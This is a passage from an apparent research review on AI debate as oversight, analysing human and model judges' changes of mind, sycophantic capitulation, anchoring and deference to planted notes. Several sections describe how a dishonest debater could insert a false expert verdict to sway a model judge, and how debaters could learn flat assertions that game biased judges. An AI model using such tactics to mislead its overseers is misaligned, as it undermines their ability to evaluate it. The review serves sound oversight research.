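Mock jurors' verdicts have no real consequences. Mock jurors often read a summary instead of watching a trial, and many never deliberate. Experimenters also tend to write balanced cases, because they can't detect influences on the verdict if everyone convicts. If the liberation hypothesis is right, balanced cases make attitudes look more powerful than they are across all trials. Using students may make attitudes look weaker, since Carlson and Russo's courthouse sample distorted evidence more than their students did.

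Trials guard against biased judgment better than debates in some ways and worse in others. The prosecution usually presents its whole case before the defence calls any witnesses, so a juror's early leaning has a long time to strengthen. Debaters alternate in short turns, so a judge hears a reply before she has settled on a favourite, though one side still speaks first unless both open at once. Courts restrict what evidence a jury may hear and punish witnesses who lie under oath. Debates lack such protections unless their designers add them, for instance by letting the judge check quotations against a source. A lawyer mostly has to answer whatever charge her client faces, while a dishonest debater may be free to choose a falsehood that fits the judge's existing beliefs.

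Lawyers also learn from verdicts much more slowly than model debaters can. If jurors with one attitude convict 59% of the time and jurors with the other 41%, a lawyer would need about 250 individual votes, half from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She usually hears one joint verdict per trial, from new jurors whose attitudes she can only guess. Developers could collect 250 individual verdicts in an afternoon and train debaters on many thousands, often from the same judges. A bias too small for most lawyers to notice could therefore considerably affect what the debaters learn to argue.

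## Do AI debates correct human judges who start with the wrong belief?

Researchers who study AI debates, unlike those who study juries, can choose questions with known answers and ask judges what they believe before the arguments start. Two recent experiments did both, using human judges and full debates. A third tested a much shorter debate on people who knew the model was usually right.

A debate can raise accuracy by correcting judges who start with the wrong answer or by helping judges who start with the right answer to keep it. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these effects, so the number of judges who changed their minds in each direction matters here as much as overall accuracy.

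### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. Rahman and colleagues kept 121 that a layperson could plausibly get wrong, such as the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

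A judge first marked a claim true or false and gave her confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could put questions to either. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side, which was right about half the time. The models could cite web pages, which included misinformation as well as accurate sources, but the judges couldn't open them. At the end the judge answered again. Rahman and colleagues analysed 448 sessions of each kind:

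| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' abstract are differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy, not gains over the judges' initial accuracy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The mainstream figure is so large because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points, while it raised sceptics' accuracy by 5 points.

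The 4.7-point difference for sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). One figure caption gives a p-value below 0.01 for it, but there were far too few sessions to support that. It is also unclear whether debate's advantage over consultancy differs between the groups, because chance could explain that difference too in a model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person.

Sceptics began with the right answer on 62% of claims and mainstream judges on 64%, so a judge's general view of the pandemic barely predicted whether she was wrong on a particular claim. Rahman and colleagues recruited judges from opposing camps, but they mostly didn't test claims on which those camps disagreed. Someone who distrusts vaccines, for example, has no obvious reason to be wrong about antibodies in men.

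### How judges responded to one adviser

The consultancy sessions show how easily these judges changed their minds when nobody argued back. The consultant sometimes agreed with the judge's first answer and sometimes opposed it:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | Sessions | Ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Disagreed | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Agreed | 90 | 18.9% |
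| Wrong | Disagreed | 83 | 74.7% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a consultant who agreed with the judge often reinforced the judge's belief, whether or not it was true, and that one who disagreed frequently met resistance. The table supports the first claim, since judges kept their answer in 86% of the sessions where the consultant agreed. It does not fit the second well, because judges switched sides 60% of the time when the consultant disagreed. They switched more often when the consultant was right (75%) than when it was wrong (51%), so they had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, but they still gave up a correct answer about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

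Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. When a consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges gave it up 61% of the time and sceptics 39%. Perhaps people with mainstream views put more trust in an adviser that cites sources. That would be reasonable in ordinary life but would lead to errors in an experiment where the adviser is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure trust, so this is a guess.

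### Ten topics few people know

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people would have weak opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments, including the 3D printing of human organs, controlled nuclear fusion and mirror-image versions of natural molecules. They took the true statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check the pairs.

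Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues call those who chose the true statement grounded and those who chose the false one erroneous, and they kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between two specific statements and said how confident they were. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

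She then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy wrote three speeches of up to 100 words, and neither knew what the judge believed. After the debate, she chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so practice and fatigue couldn't affect the result as they might have in the COVID-19 study.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

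Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise in the debate group's accuracy. The group started well below 50%, so its first guesses may have been unlucky, and guessing again would then have improved them. But only 23 people changed their answer, and 19 of them switched to the correct one. If those 23 had just guessed again, 13 or 14 would be expected to end up right, and 19 or more would do so only about once in 70 tries.

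Another 232 people read debates and answered again before they joined group discussions, so their answers test the same effect. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one set of 127 people and by 3.8 points in another of 105, but neither rise was significant after correction. When these people are combined with the first 92, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the abstract, because it comes from three and a half times as many people and doesn't depend on a group that happened to start with low accuracy.

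In the main debate group, accuracy rose most among people whose general belief was wrong, from 20.0% to 44.4%. This gain was not statistically significant on its own, and these people had more room to improve than the grounded group, whose accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Even after a debate in which one of two capable models argued for the truth, people who started with the wrong belief were still more likely to choose the falsehood.

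### Correction and protection

The percentages in both studies are detailed enough to recover how many sessions or people moved in each direction:

| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (first 92 people) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
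| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected a good share of wrong answers, but no larger a share than consultancy did. Its whole advantage was that judges abandoned a smaller share of right answers (right-hand column). Across all 324 of Carro and colleagues' debate readers, 35% of wrong answers were corrected and 16% of right answers were abandoned. The share corrected is somewhat lower than in the COVID-19 study, and the share abandoned is very close.

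The table of agreeing and disagreeing consultants helps explain this. Truthful consultants persuaded judges who started with the wrong belief 75% of the time, but in debates, where the truthful side had an opponent, the figure was only 45%. Lying consultants persuaded judges who started with the right belief 51% of the time, compared with 15% in debates. Adding an opponent therefore lowered the success rate of lying by 36 points and that of telling the truth by 30. If the two sets of sessions are comparable, this is modest evidence for the claim on which debate rests, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

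The debate and consultancy groups are not fully comparable. Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which would be expected to help them keep right answers. They began with similar accuracy, so they didn't know more about the claims. Carro and colleagues had different people in each group, but the debate judges earned more per hour on average (£16.93 against £11.48), and the exact percentages in the right-hand column mean little because they are based on 38 and 41 people. Still, the two studies have different weaknesses and found the same pattern, which makes it more believable than either study would alone.

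### Does a correction spread?

Carro and colleagues tested whether judges draw further conclusions from what they learn in a debate. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. After a debate about aircraft, for example, participants had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or only a test flight. A judge who had learned that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights might conclude that supersonic airliners existed, or might remember only the ban.

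Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is almost the same as when people answered the question they had read about. The evidence is thin. The interval on the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, which is compatible with both complete transfer and none. The 58.4% also isn't clearly above chance. Because the questions differ, nobody knows how these people would have answered the second one without a debate.

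The debaters' instructions also made transfer easier. Each debater had to argue in line with the general statement behind its side, so the honest debater on 1970s aviation policy kept mentioning Concorde, which had carried paying passengers. A debater arguing only to win the specific question might not mention the wider subject.

### Confidence after the arguments

In both studies, a single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, the consultancy judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell to 49%. The debate judges' average confidence rose from 58 to 68, and their accuracy rose to 58%. Both groups ended up overconfident, but the consultancy group was much more so.

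Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth. Lower is better, and someone who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by stating 50% confidence every time.

Judges who were confident after a debate were right more often. In a pooled sample of Carro and colleagues' debate judges, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as a training signal, but would have to discard most verdicts, since only 28% of judges were that confident. This rule would be risky on subjects where people are confident because of their politics. It works on mirror molecules because almost nobody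 starts with a strong view, so high confidence at the end mostly reflects what the judge has just read.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate was less likely to correct judges who began with more confidence in a wrong answer. It corrected 62% of those with low confidence (up to 40), 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence (above 70). Consultancy corrected 42% of the high-confidence group, though chance could explain the difference from debate. Even unbiased judges following Bayes' rule would change their minds less often when they started out more confident, so these figures can't show whether confident judges also weighed the arguments unfairly.

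### When the model is usually right

Both experiments compared debate with a consultant that was right about half the time, and few people would keep using an adviser that unreliable. If judges responded to a better adviser as Rahman and colleagues' judges responded to their consultant, an adviser that was right on about 70% of claims would bring them to the same final accuracy as debate. If judges learned how accurate this adviser was and deferred to it, they would reach that accuracy without reading the arguments.

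The gap is even wider on Carro and colleagues' questions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered 85% of them correctly before it read any debate. A person who asked it and believed the reply would have beaten the human debate judges by a wide margin. An experiment can therefore show debate beating consultancy even when trusting a good model would have beaten both. Debate still has a purpose, because it is meant to supervise models that might deceive, and deference fails completely against those.

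Recchia and colleagues tested oversight against this harder baseline. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They could talk freely with an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 according to the conference paper, GPT-4 according to the extended version), and they knew it was usually correct. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a debate with one speech on each side.

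The model alone was right on 75% of the questions. People who only talked with it were right on 69%, so they would have done better by always deferring to it. Those who first saw both arguments reached 73%, which was not distinguishable from the model's score. In the extended version, Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, which is the kind of correction debate should provide. But the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a 10-point improvement on those would add just 2.5 points overall, and that gain could disappear if people rejected a few more of the model's correct answers.

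In the main study, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers online, without any debate. For each of the 48 questions, half the freelancers also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The lists made no detectable difference overall. Freelancers were right on 73% of questions with a list and 74% without one, again no better than the model's 75%. One reason is that the lists weren't very good. For the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

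If a judge correctly understands how informative her searches are, the evidence she finds should on average lower her log-odds for false answers across many questions, though any single search can mislead her. Participants instead grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Either they gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with GPT-4, as Recchia and colleagues believe, or the web tends to mislead laypeople on the twelve questions. The second explanation is a real possibility because a model trained largely on web text may be wrong where the web is misleading.

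The participants' research helped somewhat, since they moved further toward the model when it was right than when it was wrong, by 0.72 in log-odds, or about a factor of two in the odds. Several participants said they had trusted the answer because they found nothing that disputed it. An opponent in a debate would argue against the answer, so it could in principle have helped them much more. Recchia and colleagues did not test a multi-round debate, and they knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had beaten an adviser of this kind with human judges and a leading model.

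Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. On general-knowledge questions, they found that accuracy was highest when people asked the model nothing, and that wrong answers followed longer conversations (5.6 turns on average, against 4.5 for right ones). They suggest that people simply answered when they knew and deferred when they didn't, which would raise the joint score even if no one caught the model in an error. The pattern might also arise because people talk longer about questions they find hard. Either way, a judge who contributes only facts that the model lacks will contribute less as models learn more.

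### From bioprinting to politics

These studies differ in ways that bear on whether their results would hold for a judge with a political stake in the answer:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 51 for debate, 68 for consultancy | 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy | 106 |
| Questions per judge | About 9 and 7 | 1 | 48 |
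| Measure of prior belief | Verdict and confidence, plus views on COVID-19 | Verdict and confidence, plus view of the topic | Probability of each answer |
| Source of the belief | Life during the pandemic | Vague general knowledge | Mostly the model's own answer |
| Group identity at stake | Perhaps, on some claims | Hardly | No |

Recchia and colleagues' participants had almost no opinion at the start, giving the right answer an average probability of about 0.54. They went on to confirm a belief they had taken from the model a few minutes earlier. That belief was as much about the model's reliability as about surgery or Lojban, and giving it up would not have hurt their standing with friends. If people defend even a belief like that, the problem can occur without a belief being tied to identity, but the study can't show what identity would add.

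Carro and colleagues avoided politically divisive subjects, partly because these often lack an answer that everyone accepts. They also expected confirmation bias to depend on how familiar a subject is, and thought debate might work especially well where beliefs are weak. Their result is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one.

Some of the benefit of debate should still carry over to partisan judges. Debate gives judges information, and in the randomized experiments on gun laws and the minimum wage, information moved people on both sides in the same direction. In the COVID-19 study, sceptics gained as much from debate as mainstream judges did. If partisans respond to arguments at all, debate should move them toward the truth when the true side has the better arguments.

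A judge's starting confidence can affect her verdict more than her bias does. Suppose a debate doubles the odds a judge gives the truth. A judge who is 58% sure of a falsehood, about the average starting confidence in Carro and colleagues' debates, raises her probability for the truth from 0.42 to 0.59 and changes her answer. A partisan who is 85% sure goes from 0.15 to only 0.26 and doesn't. If each also has a preference term *m* of 0.19 against the truth, roughly the size that the misread tables implied, they end at 0.55 and 0.23, so neither verdict changes. Even if people were equally fair-minded about both topics, debates of this strength could correct most people's misconceptions about bioprinting but hardly anyone's about gun control.

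In some respects, the comparison also overstates how much debate would help in politics. A partisan has often heard the main arguments before, so she learns less from a debate, and she may distrust the sources that the honest debater cites. The debaters in these experiments didn't know what the human judges believed and weren't trained against them, so *m* could exceed 0.19 when an opponent is trying to increase it. The rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues tested weren't aimed at anyone's beliefs, yet they moved verdicts about as much as debate improved accuracy here.

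A better test would use factual claims with settled answers on which the two camps initially disagree, and would randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy. One such claim, among the 121 that Rahman and colleagues used, was that hydroxychloroquine, a drug American politicians had quarrelled over, consistently helps patients hospitalised with COVID-19. But their main results group sessions by the judge's camp, not by whether the claim divided the camps, so the results for that claim are averaged with those for other topics, such as antibodies.

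## Do model judges cling to their first answer or give it up under pressure?

Developers who want many thousands of verdicts will often have to use language models as judges. Researchers have reported two opposite faults in these judges. In entrenchment, a judge keeps or strengthens its first answer despite good contrary evidence. In capitulation, it gives up an answer under pressure that carries no good evidence. The same model can do both, depending on its prompt.

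### Hiding the first answer

Unlike a person, a language model has no record of its first answer outside its prompt, so an experimenter can delete that answer and ask again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

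A second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answers.

When an adviser disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Seeing the first answer gave Gemma no new information but raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

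Gemma made the opposite mistake when its first answer was hidden. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it about the right amount. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to 37%, and it would switch.

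A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule should switch only if she is less confident in her answer than the adviser is accurate. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Should switch below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the clearest case of capitulation. The advice was worthless because 50% was random chance, as explained in the prompt. Gemma still usually followed it unless its initial confidence was fairly high.

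Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma now switched answers about equally often whether that answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Another model's answer should have influenced Gemma more than its own did, because agreement from another model is new evidence and Gemma's own earlier answer is not. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect either, because when the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time.

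OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their first answers when these were visible. GPT-4o gave too much weight to opposing advice as well, but the researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities.

A debate judge is in the same position as Gemma if it gives a verdict before the debate and the verdict stays in the conversation. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking for the judge's starting belief in a separate conversation.

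### The same argument as a rebuttal or side by side

In that experiment, the prompt passed on only the adviser's answer, with no reasons. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested what happens when a user objects. They had eight models reason step by step before answering multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. They then paired each model's reasoning with another model's reasoning for a different answer, choosing the pairs so that the model's first answer was right about half the time.

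Models adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time when its reasoning arrived as the user's next message, and 43.6% of the time when they saw both pieces of reasoning in a single prompt and picked the more accurate one. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (86.0% against 56.5%) and smaller for GPT-4.1 (36.2% against 26.5%). GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, adopting the opposing answer 37.6% of the time after a rebuttal and 46.1% of the time when the same arguments appeared side by side.

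Kim and Khashabi also tried objections with no reasoning at all. The table shows how often the models switched, averaged over all eight:

| How the model met the opposing answer | Switched when first wrong | Switched when first right |
|---|---|---|
| Both arguments side by side | 56% | 31% |
| User's rebuttal with full reasoning | 66% | 45% |
| Formal request to assess a bare answer | 32% | 16% |
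| "Are you sure? I think the answer is ..." | 65% | 43% |
| "The answer should be ..." | 93% | 76% |

The third and fifth rows contain the same information, a single letter, but the models adopted it 24.1% of the time with one wording and 84.5% with the other. The difference is about 2.8 in log-odds, which is the shift that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 17 to 1 should produce. Some of this may be sensible, because a user who states flatly what the answer should be might have the answer key or be giving an instruction. But a model that adopts the letter for either of those reasons is no longer judging the question.

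The wording had much less effect on accuracy. Assuming the models otherwise kept their own answers, they were right about 62% of the time in the side-by-side comparison, 61% after a full rebuttal and 59% after the flat assertion. The assertion corrected many wrong answers but overturned nearly as many right ones. It therefore acted much like the preference term *m*, which describes a push that doesn't depend on the truth. But this push favoured the objector instead of an answer the judge already liked, so debaters trained on such verdicts would learn to make flat assertions.

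The models did respond to good reasoning. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded 319 of the pairs. On average, it rated successful rebuttals slightly better than the original reasoning and failed ones worse.

Each model could see its own first answer in the conversation, which made Gemma less likely to change its answer in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. The models in the conversation still abandoned their first answers more often than when they compared the arguments side by side. Perhaps a user's objection affects a model more than seeing its first answer does, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, and neither varied both factors.

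### A test that needs no answer key

Contested questions often have no agreed answer, so an experimenter can't say which changes of mind were mistakes. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of entrenchment that doesn't require an agreed answer.

It uses the fact that a rational judge's expected change of belief is zero. If she could predict that a debate would make her more confident, she should already be more confident. Suppose she gives an answer a probability of 0.80 and is about to hear a witness who is right three times in four. She should expect the witness to support the answer with probability 0.65, which would raise her probability to 0.92, and to contradict it with probability 0.35, which would lower it to 0.57. The weighted average is 0.80, where she started. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

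An entrenched judge moves predictably toward whatever she already believes. To detect this, He and colleagues record a belief *b* before and after reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line to the changes:

change in *b* = β₀ + β₁ × (*b* before) + error

The Martingale Score *M* is the estimated slope β₁:

*M* = Σ (changeᵢ − mean change)(*b*ᵢ − mean *b*) / Σ (*b*ᵢ − mean *b*)²

Here *b*ᵢ is the belief before reasoning on question *i*. An invented judge answers four questions:

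| Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The mean belief is 0.50 and the mean change is zero. The numerator is 0.028 and the denominator is 0.20, so *M* is 0.14. Any one of these changes could be reasonable, but together they show that her low beliefs tend to fall and her high ones tend to rise. A negative score would mean that beliefs tend to move toward the middle.

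He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models reasoned step by step, or debated a copy of themselves, about forecasts, about opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and about whether a conference should accept a paper. For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. Averages of the published scores give this picture:

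| Subject | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | 0.14 |

He and colleagues conclude from a regression over all the data that debate reduces entrenchment. The results for forecasts fit that conclusion, but for paper acceptance, debate had a higher entrenchment score than reasoning in 13 of 18 combinations. The comparison is rough because the scores are per step, and a debate turn is not the same unit as a reasoning step.

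The debate scores describe how one model judge's belief changes as it reads a debate, because in every condition GPT-4o read the transcript as an outside observer and supplied the beliefs. Two human raters' figures correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each. However, GPT-4o reported all its beliefs at once, with the whole transcript in view. If the ending influenced the beliefs it reported for the beginning, the early figures would shift toward the later ones, and that alone would produce a positive score.

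The score can also be positive when the only error is in the starting belief. Suppose a model assigns its answers a probability of 0.60 on questions where it is right 80% of the time, and is then given the testimony of the witness who is right three times in four. Even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly, its average belief in its first answer rises to 0.65, because it started out underconfident. A positive score therefore shows that there is an error, but not that the model weighed the evidence unfairly.

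On forecasts, combinations with scores further from zero also had less accurate predictions, which suggests that the score measures a real fault. He et al. did not find this relationship for paper acceptance. They studied only how models reason from information they already have, and left their response to new outside evidence for later work.

### A verdict supplied in advance

A judge's prompt can also contain someone else's verdict before the judge has reached its own. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving records into a new database. These judges can run code, query the database and open files, so they don't have to rely on what anyone tells them. The tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the most recent models in any of the experiments here, and the open models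 Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

Brown and colleagues had each judge assess a task three times with no hint, then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's majority verdict. The false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still marked the work as failed.

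Some of these reversals may be chance. A judge that is right 60% of the time on a borderline task will often get a majority of three runs right, then get the next majority wrong even without a note. But chance doesn't explain why the wording of the note mattered so much. In a more detailed test on Sonnet 4.6, a note that asserted a fault had far more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. Notes credited to an expert had more effect than notes credited to an earlier model judge, and notes with "definitely" had more effect than notes with "might".

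Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each reversed verdict with the judge's original run and vote on what had gone wrong. In 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then overrode it to agree with the note. The open models more often invented supporting evidence or stopped looking too early. The Claude judges also reversed themselves more often after longer investigations, but the extra investigation may not have caused the reversals, since difficult tasks probably take longer and leave more room for doubt.

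What they call confirmation bias was deference, because the judge had no earlier belief in the note's conclusion. A reasonable judge should sometimes defer to an expert. Because the note always contradicted the judge, it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Sonnet 4.6 gave way to 30% of the true notes and 18% of the false ones. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals to 5%, but also cut the helpful ones to 12%.

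Even an earlier score in the prompt can sway a model judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 meant acceptance. Some prompts said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from below 4. These prompts lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 (95% interval 0.25 to 1.14), and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

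Psychologists call the pull of an irrelevant number anchoring, and a higher anchor normally produces a higher estimate. But when Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at selected models, they found that the presence of the earlier score mattered much more than its size. The models may have been responding to a sign that someone had already rejected the text. They could not know the score was random, so some of the drop could be a reasonable response to what looked like a real judgement. In a separate test on company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label turned about 10% of correct judgements into errors.

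A judge's explanation doesn't reliably reveal such influences. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave model judges the same pairs of summaries with true labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. The judges' written reasons shifted along with their rankings.

### Prompting a judge to agree

If agreeableness is the problem, prompting a judge to be more agreeable should make its judgments worse. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight prompts, ranging from an independent "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker" who values harmony over accuracy. They gave these to Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, both as debaters and as judges. The debaters started from their own answers and could change them, rather than arguing for assigned sides.

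How agreeable the judge was prompted to be made little difference. Its accuracy on common-sense questions stayed around 86% to 87% in several of the line-ups. The debaters' agreeableness mattered more. On harder academic questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst line-ups was as large as 5.9 points. The worst line-ups usually had very agreeable debaters.

One reason is that the judge had to pick one of the debaters' answers, so it could affect the result only when they disagreed and one of them was right. Total accuracy would barely change even if the judge handled those cases badly. Another possible reason is that agreeableness pushes a verdict in a particular direction only when there is one party to agree with, and this judge faced two opponents. That would also help explain why Kim and Khashabi's models did better with the arguments side by side.

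### Is a model's bias motivated?

Kahan's definition of motivated reasoning requires a goal other than finding the truth. Researchers can ask people about this goal beforehand, as Tappin and colleagues did when they asked voters whom they wanted to win. None of the experiments on models measured a goal separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so "motivated" adds little to a description of what the models did.

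The best evidence for calling this motivated reasoning is that Gemma's tendency to stick with its own answer disappeared when the researchers credited the answer to another model. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the tendency to a drive for self-consistency. They also suggest that the model may treat its earlier choice as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it, which would double-count that evidence without any wish to have been right.

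Learned agreeableness better describes how models respond to a user's rebuttal. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and people may rate agreement highly, so training can reward giving in. Agreeableness doesn't explain everything, though. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a merely agreeable model should also give too much weight to advice that supports its answer, and Gemma hardly did. Brown and colleagues use the term "motivated deference", but their evidence establishes only that deference occurs, not that it is motivated.

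A partisan brings her loyalties to every debate, but much of the bias in these experiments came from a line of text that someone could have left out. Developers might therefore reduce this bias by keeping earlier verdicts and reviewers' notes away from a model judge and giving it both arguments in one message. They can't remove the debaters' speeches, though, and a dishonest debater could use one to claim that an expert has already settled the matter. When Brown and colleagues moved their note from the judge's instructions to the middle of the record the judge was examining, the note still had roughly half its effect.

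## Do model judges assigned a belief or identity judge like partisans?

Recruiting partisans is slow and expensive, so a developer might prefer to test debates on language models instructed to act like them. This works only if a prompt can make a model treat evidence roughly as a partisan would. It helps to know first how models respond to political cues when they haven't been assigned a side.

### Models with no assigned identity

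*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political science experiments on ten models, most of them small. The original experiments had 8,558 participants in total and tried to give people either an accuracy goal or a directional goal. In one experiment, participants read about a 2007 energy law. The original researchers warned some that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law. The first warning made people agree more with their party, while the second made no difference.

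The models received the same texts and questions but no persona. Pate and colleagues then checked whether a model's support for each policy rose and fell in the same experimental conditions as people's. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists rank the conditions identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Only three models answered often enough to be scored on all four experiments:

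| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Tax cuts and Student Success Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Pate and colleagues conclude that models without personas don't mimic human motivated reasoning. That seems right, but the models could still be biased, since they might ignore the cues that sway people and respond strongly to other cues. A warning about justifying one's party affiliation also wouldn't push a model with no party in any particular direction. And the human averages are noisy, so even a second group of people wouldn't match them perfectly.

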